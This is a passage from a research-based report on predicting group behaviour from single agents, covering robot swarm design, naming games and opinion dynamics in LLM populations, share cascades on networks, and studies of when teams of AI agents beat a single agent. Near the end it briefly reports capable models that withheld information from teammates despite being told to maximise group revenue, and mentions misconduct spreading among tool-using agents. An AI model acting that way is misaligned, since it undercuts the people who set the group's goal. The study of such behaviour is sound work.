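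A more accurate simulator would help, but Hasselmann and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem. If researchers correct the errors that one set of controllers exposes, other controllers and missions may expose new ones. Hasselmann and colleagues would rather limit how closely a search can adapt to the simulator, for example by stopping it before the networks learn the simulator's quirks. Early results are promising but have not yet led to a reliable method.

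The explanation concerns the design method, not how robots gather or forage. Designers can use it to predict which kinds of controller are likely to perform worse than expected on real robots, and can act on that prediction without an account of how the robots interact.

The results from Chocolate and the human experts also suggest how to judge a language model that writes code for swarms. If the model can write any code it likes, it has the same freedom as the experts whose code did poorly on real robots, and a high score in simulation would not show that its code avoids the same problem. If it has to assemble Chocolate's modules, it does the same job as Chocolate's optimiser and can be compared with it directly. Either comparison would need tests on real robots.

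### How much understanding the modules contain

Modular design may look like a poor example of building without understanding, because somebody had to know enough about swarms to write useful modules. Hasselmann accepts in a doctoral thesis that writing them takes expertise, and that this makes modular methods harder to set up than neuroevolution.

But the modules mostly contain knowledge about a single robot, such as how to approach a light without hitting anything. They do not specify when a robot should approach the light, or what twenty robots will do if they all follow the same rule. The optimiser decided how to combine the modules, for missions devised by people who had not seen them. The designers therefore supplied much of the account of the agent but no account of the interaction. They did choose behaviours that swarms often need, such as moving towards or away from neighbours, which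 surely reflects experience with groups.

General knowledge of swarms was not enough to produce good controllers either. The experts who wrote freely could use all their knowledge, the internet and their own earlier code, but their controllers did worse on average than Vanilla's.

Neuroevolution needs human knowledge too, usually in the score. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023) describes two common problems. Some scores rate all poor controllers equally, so nothing guides the search towards better ones. For example, if a foraging score counts only completed round trips, a swarm that finds food but never brings it home scores zero, just like one that stands still. Other scores lead the search to a mediocre behaviour that is easy to find and hard to improve. Designers usually solve both problems by building their knowledge of the mission into the score.

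The more serious limitation of modular design is that the modules restrict which behaviours a swarm can produce. Vanilla's robots can detect one another but cannot exchange messages, so no combination of its modules will produce a swarm that relies on messages. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* warns that a set of modules may suit only the missions its designers had in mind. If each new mission requires people to write more modules, they are designing by hand again.

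Researchers have extended automatic design to stigmergy, in which robots or animals coordinate by leaving marks in their surroundings, as ants do with scent trails. In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) used robots built to lay and detect an artificial pheromone, and an optimiser determined how the robots used it. Swarm engineers had previously always designed such behaviours by hand. The automatically designed behaviours used the pheromone for memory and communication. They were as good as the manual ones, and in some cases better.

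All these swarms worked in laboratories. In 2023, *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* identified no real-world application of swarm robotics, so nobody had yet faced Fiorella's problem of sending an untested controller into a stranger's garden.

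## Language-model populations: group outcomes predicted from one agent's measured responses

The 50 weights in EvoStick's robot controller can be inspected, though they are hard to interpret. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can yet explain from them why the model gives one answer rather than another. But researchers can easily experiment on it by giving it the same prompt thousands of times, counting the answers, then changing one detail and counting again. This gives them a response function, the measured probability that an agent acts in a certain way given what it is shown. They can then try to predict what a group of agents will do without explaining why each one acts as it does, much as a highway authority can work from measurements of how drivers brake.

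Most of the agents in these experiments read a short text and reply with a word or a letter. They are simpler than the LLM agents that companies use, which are language models run in a loop with tools and a task.

### A preference that no single agent seemed to have

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly picked agents each chose a name from the same ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices in its last five encounters and did not mention the larger group.

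Every group nevertheless settled on one letter. Groups of three of the four models tested did so within about fifteen rounds, while those of the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. A standard mathematical model of naming games, which predates language models, reproduces the rise of agreement well, so it was predictable that the groups would agree. But the mathematical model wrongly gives each letter an equal chance of winning, when some letters won far more often than others.

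Individual preference explains some of this. When agents could use the whole alphabet, they mostly opened with A, and the groups settled on A. But groups also developed preferences when their members had none that a test could detect. The clearest case is a game with only two names, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1. With an empty memory, the model chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. After one encounter, it nearly always kept a name that had matched its partner's and dropped one that had not, but it still chose the two names about equally often overall.

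Agents first favoured M over Q at the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 84.8 per cent of the time. When the letters in that memory were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Across the most likely memories combined, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. Each extra M then entered another agent's memory, which made M even more likely.

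Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group's bias is hard to deduce from agents in isolation. Their own figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that the bias is hard to deduce from an agent whose memory is empty. All the percentages above describe a single agent's replies to a given memory, whereas the test that missed the bias used an empty memory, which an agent has only at the start.

They also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3, which is one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2. The share also depended on which name was established. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name without any added agents. An engineer who wants a stable convention therefore has to measure this share separately for each model.

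### Storing an answer for every memory

If the bias lies in how an agent responds to its memories, researchers can measure its response to every possible memory. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for games with two words. An agent that remembers five encounters, with two possible words on each side, can have 1,024 different full memories. They recorded the probability that the model would produce each word given each possible memory, then simulated agents that chose words using these probabilities. The simulations agreed closely with games played by the models themselves, and needed little enough computation to run with thousands of agents.

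Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. A single Llama agent choosing between "straight" and "gay" leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Single agents from four models had almost the same leaning between "her" and "his", but groups running two of the models settled on "her" and groups running the other two settled on "his".

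In small groups, either word could win. As groups grew, one word won more often, and beyond a certain size it won every time. That size was 2 agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

Flint and colleagues explain the large-group limit with a mean-field theory that tracks the share of agents in each memory state. Encounters move agents between states, and the shares stop changing when each state gains and loses agents at the same rate. For most word pairs, this happens only when all agents agree on one of the two words. For two pairs, "old/young" and "less/more", the theory predicts lasting mixtures in large Llama populations, and the simulated populations also failed to agree.

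This forecast assumes that any agent may meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) put Llama agents on fixed networks of 1,000 to 100,000 members and found that networks in which agents had similar numbers of contacts restored agreement on "young/old". Agreement disappeared again when the researchers kept changing who each agent's contacts were but not how many it had. The agreement therefore depended on agents keeping the same neighbours, which no measurement of one agent would have revealed and which has to be included in the account of how agents interact.

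The lookup table also has a practical limit. With ten words instead of two, a memory of five encounters has ten billion possible contents.

### When the winning word is a matter of chance

The mean-field theory doesn't apply to small groups, where chance determines the outcome. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) models how chance affects the outcome and when it stops mattering. Each agent in the model has a probability of saying each possible word. The speaker says a word drawn from its probabilities, and the listener shifts its own probabilities towards that word by a fraction α.

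Suppose all agents start out perfectly undecided. Each speaker has to say a single word, which it picks by chance. The listener treats that word as evidence and becomes slightly more likely to say the same word next. Tanaka calls the result memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a population by chance alone. This drift would not occur if speakers could transmit their full probabilities, because every listener would receive the probabilities it already held.

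A slight bias *h* towards one of two words changes the odds. Tanaka derives the approximate probability that the favoured word wins:

P(favoured word wins) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = *mNh*/α

Here *N* is the number of agents and *m* is the number of words in each message. With α = 0.2, a bias of 0.01 and one word per message, the favoured word wins about 60 per cent of the time in a group of 8, which is little better than chance. In a group of 100 it wins more than 99 per cent of the time. The bias is the same in both groups, but chance variations average out in the larger one.

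GPT-4o behaved as predicted in a game with the words "Dog" and "Cat". The winning word varied from run to run among 8 agents but was always "Cat" among 800. Tanaka also predicted that the number of encounters before agreement grows with the square of the group's size, and groups running GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close to this. These results support the theory's predictions of how outcomes change with size, but to match the actual curves Tanaka had to choose α to fit the groups' behaviour, whereas Flint and colleagues based their predictions entirely on the single agent's measured responses.

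The rules of the game also affect how the time to reach agreement scales with group size. Tanaka's agents earn nothing by agreeing, and the number of rounds they need should grow in proportion to the size of the group. Flint Ashery and colleagues rewarded matches and found that groups of up to 200 agreed in roughly the same number of rounds as small ones.

The formula implies that a designer who repeatedly tests a small group may see no favourite, even though a large group running the same model reliably picks one. Agreement is also poor evidence that agents have reasoned their way to a good answer, because the agents in this game agreed even though it had none.

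### Following the majority

In a naming game, an agent learns about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) instead gave each agent a list of all the others and the opinion each supported, either "k" or "z". The agent replied with the opinion it wished to support. Agents had no memory and updated their opinions one at a time, and each group started evenly split.

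Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, that is, its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the same S-shaped curve:

P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The models differed only in β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. Suppose 60 per cent of a group support the first opinion, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 3, an agent that updates will choose that opinion with probability 0.77, so the majority grows. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, so the majority shrinks towards an even split. The behaviour changes at β = 1. Physicists already used this equation to describe magnets, in which atoms line up with the average direction of the others, so its consequences were known. For complete agreement within a reasonable time, β must exceed about half the natural logarithm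 of the group's size, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models, β also fell as the list grew longer, which implied a critical size beyond which a group would practically never agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Simulations supported the estimates for the first two models, since the time to agreement rose steeply as groups approached those sizes.

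*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers an explanation for the fall in β. It repeated the measurement and found that agents always followed a three-to-one majority, however long the list, but their response to slight majorities weakened as the list grew. The paper therefore treats the critical size as a limit on an agent's ability to detect slight majorities in a long list. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because De Marzo and colleagues found no such weakness when they asked models to count.

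Newer models may not have the limit on group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured the curve for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The curve had the same shape as in older models, but β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew. Anyone who relied on the older models' critical sizes to keep a group from agreeing on something would have been wrong about these models.

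The curve also holds only when the model has almost no preference between the options. When "yes" and "no" replaced "k" and "z", the model's preference for "yes" was strong enough to distort the curve.

### Will a post spread?

All the agents in De Marzo's groups saw the same number of others, but on a social network one account may follow three others and another a hundred and fifty. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked which measurements of an agent are needed to predict a group where the number of connections varies.

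The simulation had 1,000 agents running mistral:7b, a small model that anyone can download. Each agent was prompted to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. It saw a post, along with the information that *m* of the *k* peers it followed supported the post, and answered yes or no on whether to share it. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun".

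A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share the post at the start. After that, each time more of an agent's contacts share the post, the agent gets a chance to share it too, even if it declined before. Sharing is permanent, and the cascade ends after a round with no new sharers.

The agents were linked in three kinds of network. Two had random links, averaging two contacts per agent in the sparser one and five in the denser one. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had far more, up to 155.

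#### Measuring one agent

The response function is *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares a post when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated it by querying the model 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*, using 147 values of *k* from 1 to 155. This took about two million queries per post.

Most theories of contagion assume that people respond either to the number of their contacts who have adopted something or to the fraction, but the model fit neither assumption. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When it saw 20 of 100, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Nobody knows why the model responds this way, but predicting the group outcome doesn't require an explanation.

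Because an agent may get several chances, *f* is not yet the probability that it ends up sharing. An agent with *m* sharing contacts has had a chance at 1, at 2 and so on up to *m*, and it has failed to share only if it declined every time. So

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

If the agent's probabilities of sharing are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 when it has one, two and three sharing contacts, it declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252. It therefore shares at some point with probability 0.748, well above the 0.6 it would have if it decided only once, with three sharing contacts.

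#### From one agent to a thousand

The simplest way to use *f* is to rerun the cascade with a weighted coin in place of the language model. Baumann and Starnini did this, and also used a mean-field theory that needs no simulation. Its unknown is *q*, the probability that the account at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared by the time the cascade stops. Such an account either was a seed or was won over by its other contacts, and each of those has shared with the same probability *q*. If *s* is the fraction of seeds, then

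*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *A*(*q*)

where *A*(*q*) is the average of *F* over all the numbers of sharing contacts that *q* makes likely. Hubs count for more in this average because more links lead to them. One starts with *q* = 0, works out the right-hand side, puts the answer back in as the new *q*, and repeats until the number stops changing.

A simplified case, in which every agent has five contacts and shares as soon as two of them have, shows how a tipping point arises. When 5 per cent of agents are seeds, *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.063 to 0.071 and settles just below 0.10, and about 12 per cent of agents end up sharing. With 6 per cent seeds, *q* keeps climbing until nearly every agent has shared. The tipping point lies between these two seed levels, where the low value at which *q* can settle disappears.

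For the real response functions, the theory gave these results:

| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Seeds needed to reach half the agents: sparse network | Denser network | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.02 | more than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
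| Right to own a gun | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Baumann and Starnini then ran the cascades with the language model making every decision, usually 100 times at each of twelve seed fractions. The outcomes followed the predictions closely, including where they tipped. On the sparse network, most agents have few contacts, so a cascade can grow only if one sharing contact is often enough to make an agent share. This was true only for the post about guns. For the other three posts, the cascade grew smoothly with the number of seeds, with no sudden jump.

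The post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, as did the first one on migration, to a lesser extent. This is a little odd because the measurement and the full simulation used the same prompts.

### What an average leaves out

Two million queries per post is a lot, and Baumann and Starnini tested an obvious way to use fewer. They averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts, keeping only its dependence on the fraction of contacts that have shared the post. In coarse-graining terms, this gives the same label to agents that behave differently.

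The averaged response failed to predict cascade size, most of all on the uneven network. There its error, averaged over the range of seeds, was between 17 and 38 per cent of all agents, depending on the post. It predicted that a post would take over the network from almost no seeds, when between 4 and 13 per cent of agents had to be seeded. This happened because agents with many contacts share a post when a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it, and the average gave these agents too much weight. It counted each number of contacts equally, however few agents had it, so the 11 per cent of agents with ten or more contacts made up 94 per cent of the weight.

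That crude way of averaging accounts for part of the error. When Baumann and Starnini weighted each number of contacts by how often a cascade would reach agents with that many contacts, the error on the uneven network fell to between 4 and 15 per cent. But no weighting removed the error entirely, and this one made the prediction worse in three of the twelve combinations of post and network.

Measuring the response in one large group, as De Marzo and colleagues had done, was no substitute either. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post took over every network from the smallest seed when they matched the fraction of contacts sharing it, but hardly anything spread when they matched the number of contacts instead.

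The averaged response is easier to measure, but Baumann and Starnini show why a factor that depends only on the network can't correct its error. To a first approximation, the error is the sum of the differences between the true and the averaged response at each combination of *m* and *k*, weighted by how often that combination occurs in the cascade. Responses to two posts can depend equally strongly on the number of contacts but at different combinations, and on the same network the resulting errors differed by a factor of about two. The direction of the error can also change. On the sparse network, the average missed the takeover by the post about guns but overestimated the spread of the other three. The forecast is least reliable near a tipping point, where an operator would most want it, because small errors in the response grow into large ones there.

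The error is zero when all agents have the same number of contacts, and it grows as the numbers become more unequal. An engineer who can choose the network could therefore make the group easier to predict by giving agents similar numbers of contacts, much as one can choose a cellular automaton's rule because it has a useful coarse description.

### Why the agreement was expected

Baumann and Starnini do not present the match between prediction and simulation as a surprise. Each decision was a separate query with no record of earlier ones, and only the post, *m* and *k* varied in the prompt. A table of *f* therefore describes the agent completely for this purpose, and replacing the model with a weighted coin would change nothing that matters. The experiment was still useful because it tested whether the mean-field shortcuts are good enough, which they were on these networks, and how wrong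 the predictions become when the measurement is incomplete.

The result still bears on whether mechanistic understanding is necessary, because it shows that measuring an agent's responses can replace an account of how the agent works. An account of how the agents interact is still needed. Baumann and Starnini knew exactly who saw what, when each agent got another chance and when the process stopped, because they had written those rules. Gauci and colleagues were in the opposite position with their gathering robots, since they had a controller of only four numbers but did not understand the interaction.

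A second prediction method also does without part of the account of how agents interact. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fits an equation like the one for magnets to observed group discussions. The fitted equation predicted discussions of questions outside the data used to fit it, and it carried over from random networks to other families of network. This is better evidence than a good fit to past runs. But fitting the equation requires running groups first, whereas one agent's response function can be used to make predictions before any group exists.

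### Memory, company and tools

If an agent has memory, its second refusal may depend on its first, so the formula for repeated chances no longer holds. Flint and colleagues avoided this problem by tabulating every possible memory, which they could do because their agents remembered only a few encounters with two words. An agent that remembers whole conversations has too many possible memories to tabulate. Baumann and Starnini propose refining the description of the agent step by step, first with a separate response for each persona and then with one that depends on history, until prediction and simulation agree. It is unknown how many steps a realistic agent would need.

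One response function per model may not be enough to predict how a mixed group behaves, although Baumann and Starnini suggest it is. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compares how readily models change their answers under the influence of peers, and a model's susceptibility could differ between a group of its own kind and a mixed one. If so, each model has to be measured in the particular mix where it will be used, and the number of measurements grows quickly.

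Replacing the model with a stronger one makes the whole table out of date, as the newer measurements of β illustrate. Measuring again is at least routine, since researchers can run the same two million queries on the new model. Baumann and Starnini used one small model, one prompt and four posts, so nobody knows whether a more capable model's responses would be as regular between the measured points, or whether rewording a post would change the responses.

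Group outcomes are harder to predict when agents can use tools. The agents in these studies could only say yes or no, or pick a word, and the experimenter decided in advance what each would see. An agent that can write files, run programs and contact others changes what the rest of the group sees. Misconduct, for example, can then spread by routes that the response function doesn't cover because nobody thought to include them in the measurement.

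### Populations outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers a rough check on how agents behave without an experimenter. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 active agents there in eight months, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign of the convergence on shared habits that the naming games might lead one to expect. The site's range of topics soon became stable, but individual agents hardly adapted to feedback, and agents that interacted directly did not grow more alike.

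This is consistent with the laboratory results, since agents on Moltbook earn no points for matching a partner's word. It suggests that agreement depends at least as much on the game as on the agents. The evidence is uncertain, however, because observers dispute how many of the accounts are autonomous and how much people steer them.

Researchers also cannot safely study a few members of a large population and scale up. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) used two weeks of data on 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky to divide the credit for a topic's popularity among them. For one topic, the tenth of users with the most followers received 24 per cent of the credit. When the same calculation was run on samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, as a small simulation might do, the top tenth received 48 per cent. Random samples of 100 gave the very top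 accounts too little credit. The paper proves that no single rescaling factor is guaranteed to reconcile the small sample with the whole, except when the quantity of interest is a simple sum over individuals. Baumann and Starnini had reached much the same conclusion about averaged responses by a different method.

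## Teams of AI agents at work: fitted rules for when more agents help

Nobody can tabulate every response of an agent that searches the web, edits files and sends messages. To find out whether a team of such agents will outperform a single agent, researchers usually run many teams, record how often each succeeds, and try to fit a rule that links success to things a designer can measure.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs, which they call architectures:

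- A single agent does all the work and keeps the whole history in view.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides the task among three agents and reviews what they send back.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus.
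- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also exchange some messages directly.

Teams can look better than single agents merely because they use more computing power. Kim and colleagues therefore gave every design the same prompts, the same tools and the same total allowance of text, which averaged about 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per task. Messages between agents counted towards this allowance, so a team had less of it left for reasoning than a single agent did.

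The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study that also gave single agents and teams equal computing power. The study found that a single agent was almost always the best choice or as good as the best. Its tasks involved only reasoning about text. Teams did better when the researchers had badly corrupted the text, and they helped weak models more than strong ones.

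### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues first ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five designs on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. A revised version added two benchmarks of software work, bringing the total to 260. The table compares the best and worst teams with a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
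|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent: questions for a financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench: office jobs such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench: jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
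| SWE-bench Verified: repairing reported software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft: crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative. Centralised teams raised the success rate on the financial questions from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, while independent teams lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. The average change across all benchmarks and designs was −0.3 per cent, so simply adding agents made almost no difference overall.

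Records of the runs suggest why the two extremes differ. A financial question often splits into parts, so one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to work through the parts one at a time and tends to search each less thoroughly.

To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, had a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the only necessary work to a third. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* explains that in longer tasks, each crafting step also changes the materials that later steps depend on, so agents can't usefully work on the steps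 in parallel.

A designer can roughly predict from this that a team will do better if the task can be divided, and a single agent will do better if each step depends on the last. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, but the scores did not capture this difference. Finance-Agent, where teams did very well, scored 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they did very badly, scored 0.419. The researchers had also adjusted the scores to fit the teams' observed results, so the scores would not have been predictions even if they had clearly separated the two benchmarks, and someone still has to judge whether a new task can be divided.

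### A formula that weakened when the tasks changed

The main product of the experiment is a formula with 20 fitted parameters that predicts success rate. Its inputs include the model's score on a general capability index, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate on the task, and several measures of how teams coordinate.

The usual measure of how well such a formula predicts is R²:

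R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 1 for a formula that predicts perfectly and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. A formula with 20 parameters can easily overfit, so Kim and colleagues used cross-validation. They divided the configurations into five parts, fitted the formula to four, used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this for each part.

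Kim and Liu (2026) reported a cross-validated R² of 0.513 for 180 configurations on four benchmarks in their summary for Google Research, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. Another version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* gives 0.524 for the same number of configurations. With 260 configurations on six benchmarks, R² fell to 0.373, so the typical prediction error rose from about 70 per cent to 79 per cent of the error from always guessing the average. Replacing the general index with each model's average score as a single agent on the six benchmarks raised R² to 0.413.

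The formula still identified the best of the five designs in 87 per cent of held-out cases, the same share as before the revision. Random choice would succeed in 20 per cent of cases, and a rule based on capability alone succeeded in 54 per cent. The ranking can be right even when the predicted scores are wrong, because it depends only on the differences between designs. Suppose the formula predicts 50 per cent for a single agent and 55 per cent for a team, and the true figures are 30 and 33. Both predictions are at least 20 points too high, which gives a poor R², but a designer using them still picks the team. An error in judging a task's difficulty affects all five designs alike, so it does not change their ranking.

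However, the held-out cases came from benchmarks already used to fit the formula with other models or designs. In an early version of the paper, Kim and colleagues reported an R² of 0.89 when they left out a whole benchmark, and presented this as evidence that the formula worked on unseen kinds of task. In the revision, they say instead that it is difficult to predict absolute success rates across such different tasks with a single formula, and they recommend using it to choose a design within a known kind of task.

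They also tested the formula on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. The formula ranked the hybrid team first for all three, with a predicted success rate of 56 per cent. Hybrid teams reached only 39, 44 and 40 per cent, and a centralised or decentralised team was best each time. Yet the predictions for teams were wrong by only about 6 points on average. A formula can therefore rank teams wrongly even when its predicted success rates are roughly right. The opposite happened when the benchmarks changed, as the formula still ranked the teams correctly but its predicted rates were wrong.

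Coordination measures also add less to the formula's accuracy than its length suggests. A version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents has four parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.360. The other sixteen parameters add 0.013. By the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, the full formula is the worst of the four versions that Kim and colleagues compared. One reason may be that they used a single value of each coordination measure for each design, whatever the task. For example, they entered centralised teams as always taking 285 per cent more turns than a single agent, so the formula can't account for a team coordinating smoothly on one benchmark and badly on another.

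### Does a team multiply errors?

The study's best-known finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. Kim and Liu describe the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and recommend an orchestrator as a bottleneck where the work is checked.

Single agents failed at 53 per cent of the tasks and independent teams at 63 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The revision separates this ratio of failure rates, which it puts at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, from the larger figures, which estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures. The larger figures have no clear effect of their own on success once the formula accounts for the other measures.

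A count of particular mistakes gives better evidence for the orchestrator. Single agents lost track of something they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised teams. But teams also make mistakes that one agent cannot, such as misreading a message or doing another agent's task. These mistakes affected 1.8 per cent of cases in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communicating. Independent teams made none, because their agents never communicated. Their poor results also reflect a design that put them at a disadvantage, since a simple majority vote might have removed some of the errors that their last step passed on.

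### The ceiling near 45 per cent

Kim and colleagues report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45 per cent of a benchmark's tasks. The reasoning is that a strong agent leaves little to gain, while the cost of coordinating stays the same. In the formula, the effect of adding agents is roughly proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. This falls to zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 per cent.

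The position of the ceiling is uncertain because the 0.040 estimate is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the ceiling anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to nearly 0.7 above it. The 0.236 estimate is also in some doubt. Results from the same benchmark resemble one another, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less evidence than 260 independent observations. After allowing for this, Kim and colleagues found that a term at least this strong would turn up by chance about one time in ten. They call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the term that passed this stricter test is a different one. It indicates that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents also do well, which is unsurprising and doesn't imply a ceiling.

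They checked the threshold on the two software benchmarks, where it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94 per cent of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Their published scores give the same figure, 15 out of 16, if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. But each score comes from only twenty tasks, and in five of the fifteen correct predictions the best team and the single agent differed by one task. Taking the best of four noisy scores also favours the teams. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, and these results could not support a much stronger claim.

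The rule held fairly well for the newest models tested. Gemini 3 Flash on its own solved 80 per cent of the sampled tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 60 per cent on Terminal-Bench, and no team beat it on either benchmark. On BrowseComp-Plus it solved 34 per cent alone, and the best team reached 48 per cent. GPT-5.2 alone scored exactly 45 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, and its best teams scored three percentage points higher.

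These models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which companies were running in large swarms by the autumn of 2026. There are two reasons not to apply the 45 per cent ceiling to those swarms. First, it comes from teams that shared about 4,800 tokens per task, whereas a company that adds agents normally adds computing power as well. Second, whether a single agent passes 45 per cent depends on the task as much as on the model. A stronger model passes it on old benchmarks, but its users then give it harder work, at which a single agent may again fail most of the time. The ceiling is therefore not evidence that strong models no longer benefit from teams at all.

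More capable agents do not always cooperate better. In the experiments in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, all the agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by helping one another. Groups running OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while groups running the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models together did worse than one alone. If poor cooperation is a habit rather than a limit of ability, developers may be able to train it away, and every rule fitted to the earlier models will then be out of date.

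### How many agents is a team worth?

In 1913 the French engineer Max Ringelmann reported that people pulling together each pull less hard as their number grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar loss in groups of agents that answer questions. Their unit is the effective team size, the number of fully independent agents that would supply as much evidence as the actual team:

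*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the number of agents and ρ measures how strongly their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. Statisticians use the same correction when they survey several people from one household. Ten agents with a ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents.

The correlation may itself change as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that it follows

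ρ = *c* × *N*^(−β)

so two numbers, *c* and β, describe a whole range of team sizes. If β is 0, the correlation stays the same however many agents join, and the effective size can never exceed 1/*c*. If β lies between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly. Only if β is at least 1 does it grow in proportion to the team.

They tested this on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems in words, with up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In one condition it saw the others' answers, and in two others it saw either only its own earlier answer or irrelevant answers to different questions. The debating agents had a *c* of 0.57 and a β of about 0. Without the debate, β was about 0.25 and *c* could be as low as 0.33. The law then gives these effective sizes:

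| Agents | Debating (*c* = 0.57, β = 0) | Revising without debate (*c* = 0.33, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
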